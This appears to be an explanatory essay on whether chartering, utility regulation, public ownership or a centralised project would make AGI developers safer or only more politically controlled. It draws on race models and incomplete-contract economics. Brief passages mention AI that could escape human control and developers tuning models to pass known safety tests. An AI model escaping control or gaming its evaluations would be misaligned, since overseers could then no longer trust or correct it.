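# Would a Chartered or Utility-Regulated AGI Developer Be Safer, or Only More Politically Controlled?

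## The proposals and what each would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the United States, the developers trying to build it are private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Congress has passed no comprehensive law on what they may build or release. Some politicians and scholars want to require AGI developers to hold a public charter. Others want to regulate them roughly as states regulate electricity companies, or bring them into public ownership.

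Supporters of these plans expect a government to hold developers to safety conditions and end racing, in which developers cut safety work to reach a capability before a rival. Critics expect the government to use developers for military purposes, shield them from lawsuits or draw them into party politics.

### Four arrangements

A public charter is a government grant of the right to operate, with conditions that the government can enforce by revoking the grant. The firm remains privately owned. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) recounts how American legislatures in the early nineteenth century chartered turnpikes, canals, railroads and banks as monopolies, then had to impose special voting rules on the companies to stop them overcharging. Later in the century, general incorporation laws spread, and antitrust law and federal regulation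 took over much of the role of charters.

Under public-utility regulation, a public commission has ongoing control over a private firm's entry, prices, service and investment. With a charter, the government has most of its bargaining power when it grants or renews the charter, whereas a commission always has some. Real proposals combine charters with utility regulation.

A public developer is one that the state owns and runs, and it may have private competitors. A centralised project is a single government-led effort that replaces or absorbs competing developers.

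| | Public charter | Public-utility regulation | Public developer | Centralised project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the developer? | Private investors | Private investors | The state | The government that leads it, alone or with partners |
| Who may enter the market? | Firms that obtain a charter | Firms that the commission admits | Private rivals may still compete | Nobody else |
| Who approves releases? | The chartering body, if the charter has such a condition | The commission, as far as its control over service reaches | Its managers, under whatever oversight the legislature sets | The officials in charge |
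| Who funds it? | Investors and customers | Investors and customers, at prices the commission controls | Taxpayers, perhaps with user fees | Taxpayers |
| Who can dismiss its leaders? | The company's board | The company's board | A president, minister or public board, depending on the statute | The political leaders who set it up |

The bottom row matters for regulators too. Some statutes give the head of an agency or public corporation removal protection, a legal limit on a president's power to dismiss that person. Without this protection, a new president can replace whoever approves the releases.

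### Jayapal's charter

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, released a legislative framework for a National AI Charter Act, which has not been introduced as a bill. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the framework is modeled on the national bank charter, with its continuous oversight and separation of business lines, and on the federal testing that nuclear materials and dangerous weapons undergo before release.

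Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

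The leading developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so the specialist authority would charter the start-ups and Congress would vote on the firms closest to AGI. This resembles the old practice of legislatures granting charters firm by firm. A developer would need a majority, and members could ask for things unrelated to safety in exchange for their votes.

Ten years is also a long time in an industry where new models replace old ones within months. Between votes, the government's control would come mainly from its powers over testing and shutdown. A company would have to show that a high-risk system is safe, in tests at an isolated government facility, and get federal approval before releasing it. Officials and certified nonprofit groups could keep testing the system while it was in use. Companies would also have to be able to shut their systems down in an emergency, and federal safety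 inspectors could trigger a shutdown by direct order.

Jayapal went further in her own article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026). She describes an outright ban on deploying models with catastrophic risks, including "any scenario where AI could escape human control". Executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. No developer could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since no test rules out every scenario. In practice, the people who set the pass mark would decide what the ban covered.

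The framework would reserve seats on the company's board for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a board of seven or more, the other directors would still hold a majority. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The certifications may have more effect than the board seats, because executives would be personally at risk if they signed a false one.

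The framework would also restrict corporate structure. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, runs a store, rents out computing, offers AI models through its Bedrock service and develops its own Nova models. It is hard to say whether Amazon would have to break up, because the framework does not define "AI company" and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, does not explain how its limits would apply to companies with different structures. It is also unclear whether a shop with a customer-service chatbot would need a charter.

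Much of the remaining text concerns other harms. It would restrict the use of copyrighted work and surveillance data, forbid companies to make employees train the systems designed to replace them, and tax certain uses of data to fund payments to Americans. Conduct that already breaks another law would also violate the charter, and the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal promises "serious, mandatory consequences" for it. Mandatory penalties would make it harder for officials to spare a company they favour. But officials would still choose what to investigate, and the long list of conditions would give them many possible violations to look for.

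Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens the loss of a charter to a corporate death penalty, and notes that President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry.

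### Treating AI as a utility

Jayapal's separation rule has a long history in utility law. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying commodities, with one exception, from any company in which they held a stake. A railroad that also sold goods had a reason to favour its own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman see the same problem in AI, which they divide into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer and also operate in others. Separation would leave a cloud provider selling computing capacity to any customer, much as a power company sells electricity.

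Narechania and Sitaraman's alternative is to let a firm stay in both businesses but require it to treat rivals as it treats itself. The firm would publish its prices, and in some cases a regulator would set them at a level that still gave investors a reasonable return. They think this is second best because an official would have to study a firm's conduct to find discrimination, which is harder than seeing that the firm is in a forbidden line of business. They would also require rival systems to work together, so that customers could switch. They do not ask for a single commission with control over entry and investment.

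They answer the objection that AI moves too fast for regulators by arguing that the industry's structure changes much more slowly than the models do. Waiting also does harm, because companies use the time to gain the political strength to block regulation later.

Less of this bears on safety than the word "utility" suggests. Narechania and Sitaraman are mostly concerned with market power, and many of their tools make entry easier. That works against the hope of ending racing, since easier entry means more racers. A duty to serve all comers is also hard to reconcile with a duty to turn dangerous customers away. However, they point out that every user passes through the cloud and model layers, so a law could make providers liable for what customers do, or require customers to hold a licence. They add that neither competition nor regulation is sure to cure harms such as biased output.

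Their article is unusually frank about political control. They prefer agencies to courts partly because agency governance is "more responsive to political changes and popular opinion". A critic of charters could object to that same responsiveness.

### Public laboratories

Their list also includes the public option, a service that a government provides alongside private ones. Schneier and Sanders propose a larger step in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay. They argue that the government should take over the two companies instead of letting them collapse, but only if the companies fail in the financial markets.

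One proposal would split each company in two. The part that develops products would resemble a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and with pay in line with the civil service. The computing part would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on fees. The proposal mentions in passing that others would have the government take shares in the companies, which is a different and milder idea.

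The argument for safety here depends on changing the goal. Schneier and Sanders call AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social". They want the laboratories to make useful tools and to limit the resources spent on training according to cost and public benefit. Such a public developer would no longer be an AGI developer. Any private laboratories that survived could carry on as before, and might hire the researchers who refused civil-service pay. Schneier and Sanders accept the loss of those researchers. They also assume that Congress would watch a laboratory more closely than venture capitalists do. As historical support, they list public institutions' inventions in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, but the list does not show that those institutions developed technology safely.

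### Private ownership, widely spread

The usual model for a centralised project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom (2025) treats it as a warning in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the project existed, and Harry Truman did not know while he was vice president. Bostrom doubts that a nationalised AGI project would stay under democratic control, because AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work.

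Bostrom prefers to keep AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. The host government would still write the safety rules, and it could block a product or halt work on more advanced models until a company met its standards. But it would give up some of its current powers by promising not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise harder to break, the company could put data centres in several countries. Bostrom thinks present arrangements already come close to this, so much of his practical advice is to resist nationalisation.

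He is neutral between a version with several companies and a version with one. In the first, if one company holds back a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead. In the second, the government could waive antitrust law, subsidise the favoured company and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. Development would then be centralised but privately owned, so how many developers there should be is a separate question from who should own them.

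Bostrom also assesses fairness with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and the rest get none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, would therefore score 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom puts worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

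The gap is small, the figure for shares is his own rough estimate, and neither number measures safety. The figure for shares also describes who would receive the profits. Control could be much more concentrated than income, because in his illustration some shares carry one vote and others a thousand, although he would like both to be spread widely.

A harder problem with the promises is that Bostrom's legal devices protect mainly against seizure, which is only the most visible form of state control. A government that can halt a company's releases can obtain many concessions from it without owning any shares. Growing state control over private developers through contracts, reporting, equity and pressure is called soft nationalisation.

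### Audits without a charter

Bostrom leaves the content of the safety rules to governments. One possible set of rules, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is before Congress and would need no charter or change of owner. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill dates from July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In this debate, "frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given time.

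According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed private bodies called "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill fixes no detailed technical standards in law, so methods can change as models do. Fathom, which also supports the bill, points out that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved inadequate.

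Competition among verifiers could weaken oversight if developers chose the most lenient ones. The obvious remedy is to revoke those verifiers' licences, but the government holds that power, so this brings back some political control. The bill also has an emergency clause that would let the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

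The sponsors' earlier draft, released in June, relied more on private oversight. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described audits twice a year, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and no federal veto over a release. The draft also gave the auditors a liability shield, a legal rule that bars, caps or transfers a firm's duty to pay for harm. It ordered a study of "jawboning", the informal pressure that agencies put on AI platforms over content, so its sponsors were considering at least one kind of political control.

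The sharpest dispute over the bill concerns state laws. Jayapal would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override some of their laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for three years. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel that three years is a lifetime in AI (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

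Audit laws would be easier to pass than charters. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Rebecca Kern explains that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI legislation in New York and Illinois, so a similar federal law would meet less resistance from the industry. That is also a reason to ask how much such a law would require beyond what the companies were already willing to do.

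### How to tell "safer" from "politically controlled"

A developer can become both safer and more politically controlled. An arrangement makes a developer safer if it makes that developer less likely to cause serious harm. Political control is the power of officeholders to direct a developer's work, for public ends or their own. A federal inspector who shuts down a model that failed its tests exercises political control and makes people safer. The inspector could use the same legal power to shut down a sound model because its maker had annoyed the White House, and only that case would support the critics.

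Evidence of greater safety would include fewer or milder incidents, more spending on safety work, and releases that a developer delayed or cancelled after poor test results. However, a charter that requires reporting will increase the number of known incidents even if the true number falls, and safety spending can go to paperwork. A delay is stronger evidence when the developer or its regulator can identify the fault that caused it and the repair that ended it.

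The clearest evidence of political control, by contrast, is redirection, a shift of a developer's work from its stated mission to military or intelligence aims. Redirection is political control even if it is lawful and popular. Partisan conditions are a second sign. A government might make approval depend on how a model treats political topics, or on whom a company hires or funds.

Selective enforcement is harder to prove because it requires showing that officials treated two firms differently when the firms had behaved alike and safety didn't justify the difference. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the June draft would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and he names five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few firms, well-matched pairs will be rare, so much of the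 usable evidence has to come from industries with longer records.

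## Models of racing and what a charter would do to them

Supporters of charters expect them to end racing by removing developers' reason to cut safety work. Because this claim is about incentives, game theory can test part of it before any government grants a charter.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect, because the race ends before they finish.

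A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would rather have a disaster than lose.

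Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the follower would have to drop its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *D*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

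(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so Armstrong and colleagues give its safety level as *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The follower could then overtake only at a safety level of about 0.3, which is no better for it than the 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) it can expect from letting the leader win. With enmity still at 1, the leader would have needed a lead of 0.5 to be equally safe, so making rivals less hostile can improve safety as much as a much longer lead.

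### More teams and more information

The general version has *n* teams, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means skill counts for more than risk-taking. The table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
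| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger because they narrow the gap between the top two. When every team's capability is public, that gap averages *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. In the table's example, it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

As an exception, having more teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

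Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because then none of them knows that it is in a close race. This seems like a reason to leave reporting requirements out of a charter.

However, the result depends on each team choosing its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

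If that risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year with racing and 5% with pacing. Pacing is then better for the two firms combined if racing carries more than about a 5% annual risk of disaster. Either firm may still be tempted to race, because a lead raises its own profit and lowers its rival's.

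Secrecy strengthens this temptation. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. In their model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that learns it is in a close race can only cut its safety.

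The dynamic model is closer to how AI companies work, since they release models repeatedly and can change their plans. It supports a charter that requires firms to disclose what they have built internally well before release. The federal tests in Jayapal's framework would come just before release, which may be too late to reveal a sprint. A charter might also need less force than its supporters suppose, because where racing and pacing are both possible, a regulator may only have to convince each firm that the others will slow down.

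### One chartered firm or many

A chartered monopoly would have no domestic rivals. If it had no foreign rivals either, it would win at any safety level, so in the 2013 model it would choose a safety level of 1. This is the strongest formal argument for having only one developer, but in the model, competition is the only reason to hurry. In practice, investors or the government might also set a deadline.

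The benefit may also be smaller than it looks because competition does some good. Competitors examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They add that teams inside a single project might still race each other.

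Chartering every firm leaves the domestic rivals in place but can set a common safety floor. The 2013 paper does not model a floor, but one is easy to add. If every firm's safety must be at least *f*, the follower cannot overtake a leader whose safety is below *f* + *D*. The leader's safety becomes the larger of *D*/*e* and *f* + *D*, again capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and a floor of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.7, whether enmity is 1 or 0.4. Raising the floor to 0.8 raises the leader's safety to 1, the same as the monopoly's. So domestic racing is not in itself a reason to merge the developers if the government can enforce a strict enough floor. Hadshar and Davidson's suggested options include one of this kind, in which competing projects would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

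The proviso is a large one. In the model, everyone can see a firm's safety level, but a regulator has to estimate it from tests. A firm that can make its system look safer than it is effectively lowers the safety floor it has to meet. The floor also has to be the same for every firm. If Congress voted on the largest firms one at a time, as under Jayapal's framework, it could give two rivals different conditions, and the firm with the looser conditions would have an advantage in the race.

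A domestic charter does not bind a foreign developer at all. Suppose the chartered firm leads a foreign rival by 0.2 and enmity is 1. The floor then has these effects:

| Floor on the chartered firm only | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chartered firm | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | Foreign rival | About 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.5 | Foreign rival | About 0.3 | About 70% |

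A floor of 0.3 makes disaster more likely because, to win, the rival has to go below it by the full size of the chartered firm's lead. A floor of 0.5 makes disaster less likely because the rival can take more care and still win, but the chartered firm then loses the race. Few governments would accept that loss. They would be more likely to settle for a weak floor like 0.3, the worst choice in this example, or to waive the floor when the foreign rival gets close.

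### When the rival is abroad

A monopoly also leaves the foreign rival in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, but their reasoning also works for one rival at a time, so the leader's safety is the lowest value of *D*/*e* among its rivals. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one. If enmity is 1 towards both, the domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1, and removing that rival raises it to 0.4. But if enmity between the American firms is only 0.2, the domestic rival would allow a safety level of 0.5. The Chinese rival already limits the leader to 0.4, so removing the domestic rival would not make the leader any safer.

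Merging the American firms could still help by lengthening their lead over China. In *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a long lead. He thinks that with a lead of two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying six months at a critical point to check that its systems were under control.

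In a companion chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that private laboratories could not use the lead in this way unless they coordinated, since each would fear the others. He expects them to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort. A charter that imposed the same pause on every firm would solve this coordination problem without a merger, but he argues that regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

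Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the argument about having a lead over rivals to a coalition of democracies. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project and pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. AGI would arrive sooner, but the project's lead would let it stop and start development. The note tentatively ranks this above a project run by the United States alone and above regulated private firms.

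However, the lead might not grow. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would probably speed up in response to a centralised American project and try harder to steal its model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. A merged project might be slower because of bureaucracy and less varied research. Pausing might also be politically harder after the project's founders had justified it as a way to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race between the two countries, though they call the overall case very unclear. They say this guess would be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond.

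With enmity at 1, if pooling widened the American lead from 0.4 to 0.6, safety would also rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If China centralised too and narrowed the lead to 0.2, safety would fall to 0.2, half its original level.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a more serious objection, which concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. If that is true, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before the project was finished.

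They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its adversaries might not understand what ASI could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but that is unlikely to work at that scale. Or China might believe that it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety is also long enough to frighten the country that is behind.

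Aschenbrenner recognises the risk of sabotage. He would protect the data centres and offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But by then China would have to trust a promise it could not enforce, so it might prefer to act before the United States gained that lead.

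Katzke and Futerman think that mutual restraint is a realistic alternative. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other also holds back but prefers to race if the other is racing. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their definition.)

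If the other side holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, so even quite poor verification would be enough. But the result depends on the large gap between 10, the value of mutual restraint, and 2, the value of winning alone. Anyone who thinks winning alone is worth more than 10 will reject it. Aschenbrenner is close to that position, and calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that broke it in secret could gain a permanent advantage within months. Katzke and Futerman answer that the data centres are too big to hide, but concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites.

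*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) allows for both views. Two countries each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. Unlike in the 2013 model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Both countries pause if they both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it less serious and are nearly level. There is also a range in which either outcome is stable.

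The fourth case is the troubling one for a centralised project. The leading country pauses because its lead is large, but the country behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may not behave like participants in a game, but if they do, a longer American lead would make the Chinese project more dangerous. In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so this danger is left out.

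### The assumptions that matter most

Aschenbrenner's argument works in the 2013 model because a leader there gains nothing by winning early, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real developer could use that time to build a stronger system or a weapon, in which case a longer lead would not improve safety. Any charter meant to produce a useful lead would have to specify who can order a pause and for how long. Without such a rule, a monopoly is a weaker proposal than several firms held to the same strict minimum safety standard.

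A charter's effect on enmity matters as much as its effect on the length of the lead, but arguments about the lead tend to leave it out. If a national project doubles the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but alarms China enough to raise enmity from 0.4 to 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

To limit enmity, the project proposed in Forethought's 2026 note would reserve a tenth of its equity for countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. A purely American monopoly could make similar offers, but the draft treaty also gives the other founding members kill switches in the data centres, so they would not have to rely on an American promise.

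## Models of public and private control over safety

A minimum safety standard can only cover what its drafters thought to include. A charter might require a developer to run certain tests and guard its model weights, but it cannot list every shortcut staff will find or every precaution they might invent. The same is true of a company's written mission. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and several of their models examine who should control the decisions the contract doesn't cover.

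### Who decides when the contract is silent

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compare a government that runs a service itself with one that pays a private contractor to run it, using prisons as their main example. They note that any regulatory policy is also an incomplete contract. A privately owned developer with a charter is therefore in much the same position as the contractor.

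The contract fixes a basic service and a price. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β*(*i*) after the cost of the improvement. Neither kind of change breaks the contract. The government and the manager can both see the results but could not prove them to a court.

Whoever owns the facility has the right to approve these changes. A private manager can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings. But to get paid for an improvement, the manager has to bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally.

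A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, so the damage from a cut counts in the bargaining. But the manager earns less from good ideas, because the government could hire someone else and still keep part of the gain. The share it would lose is *λ*, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Managers add effort until one more dollar's worth of it earns them a dollar. In the table, a prime mark means the effect of one more unit of effort.

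| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Private manager | *c*′ = 1 | *β*′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | *λ*(*c*′ − *b*′)/2 = 1 | *λβ*′/2 = 1 |

The private manager cuts costs too much because that manager's condition omits the damage, *b*′. Both managers do too little to improve quality, and the public manager usually does less than the private one.

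Hart and colleagues show that private provision is better if cost cuts barely harm quality, or if there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better if the harm from cost cuts nearly cancels the savings, provided that either quality improvements are unimportant or public employees have almost as much reason to make them as private ones do.

### A worked example

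Suppose "quality" is the part of AI safety that a charter does not cover. The numbers are illustrative, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Let *c*(*e*) = 20√*e*, *β*(*i*) = 20√*i* and *λ* = 0.5. Each dollar saved reduces the value of safety by 80 cents.

For the private developer, *c*′ is 10/√*e*, which equals 1 when *e* is 100, so the developer saves 200 and does 160 of damage. Half of 10/√*i* equals 1 when *i* is 25, so its improvements add 100. The same steps for a public developer give the second column.

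| $ million | Private developer | Public developer |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from cuts | 200 | 10 |
| Safety lost through cuts | 160 | 8 |
| Safety gained through improvements | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of effort | 125 | 6.5 |
| Net benefit to society | 15 | 45.5 |

The private developer produces twice as much new safety but ends up less safe, because its cuts destroy more than it adds. Different assumptions can reverse the result:

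| Assumptions | Net benefit, private | Net benefit, public |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 45.5 |
| Each dollar saved destroys 20 cents of safety | 135 | 71.8 |
| 80 cents, but safety research is twice as productive | 240 | 176.8 |
| The same, and public staff are irreplaceable (*λ* = 1) | 240 | 303 |

The third row is the best case for private developers. If safety depends mainly on inventing new methods, private developers' stronger incentive to invent can outweigh a lot of corner-cutting. The last row suggests that a public laboratory could catch up by giving its researchers more of the credit and rewards for their ideas, which would be hard with flat civil-service pay.

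In every row, a cut does less harm than the amount it saves. Hart and colleagues assume this throughout, although they acknowledge it may not be true. For AGI, the opposite case is the alarming one, since skipping a test might save a few million dollars and cause far more harm. Under their bargaining rule, the government would then pay a private developer to drop the shortcut, which would give the developer a reason to invent dangerous shortcuts and threaten to use them. If officials never noticed the shortcut, the developer would use it.

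### What a charter can reach

A charter can give officials some of the owner's right to approve changes without changing who owns the developer, as Jayapal's framework would for releases. But officials would have less say over daily decisions inside the laboratory, such as how many people monitor an experiment or how long they spend on an odd result.

Prison contracting shows how much detailed rules can leave out. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but many of them required a written policy without specifying its content. Esmor, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, had a contract that specified what types of workers to hire, but it could still hire former warehouse guards. Esmor also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them. When a riot started in June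 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Hart and colleagues favour private firms for making weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a great deal. They favour public control of nuclear weapons once the weapons exist. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait until a private contractor breaks the contract, which could be too late. An AGI developer would both invent and guard a powerful technology, so the argument for private ownership could weaken as its systems became more dangerous.

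Competition could also reduce harmful cuts, because a private firm that lets quality fall loses money if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. This works poorly for catastrophic risk, because customers cannot easily see it and most of the victims would not be customers.

### Judging a developer by its test scores

Regulators will rely on what they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the danger of this with teachers. Teachers who are paid according to their students' exam results may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the exam does not cover.

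In the simplest version of their model, a worker has one task that an employer can measure and one that it cannot. If the worker does not mind financial risk, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose *k* is 0.5. If both kinds of work are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5, so even a small bonus for measured results does harm.

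Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a job that is worthless unless someone does the unmeasured part. If the measured and unmeasured tasks draw on the same pool of attention, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on workers being willing to do some work without a bonus.

A charter that blocks a release until the model passes required tests makes the developer's revenue depend on those tests. This would give the developer a very strong incentive to tune its models to the known tests and neglect hazards that nobody can test for yet. However, a pass mark removes the incentive to keep raising scores after the model has passed.

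Without the tests, though, a private developer's owners would still profit from every sale, so the developer would not be like an employee on a fixed wage. The tests may be needed to counter this profit incentive, even if they distort safety work. A public laboratory with fixed salaries is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, provided its staff already care about safety.

They also suggest giving measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable ones to another. A chartered developer could have one team that prepares models for the official tests and another that looks for unfamiliar hazards. The second team would receive fixed pay, with no bonus or shares that gained value from a release.

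### When politicians give the orders

Hart and colleagues' basic model has an official who wants what is best for society, whereas Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) assumes a politician who wants political support. This politician benefits when a firm hires workers it does not need. The paper's real-world examples also include political influence over what firms make and where they locate. French politicians, for instance, wanted Concorde instead of an airliner with wider commercial appeal.

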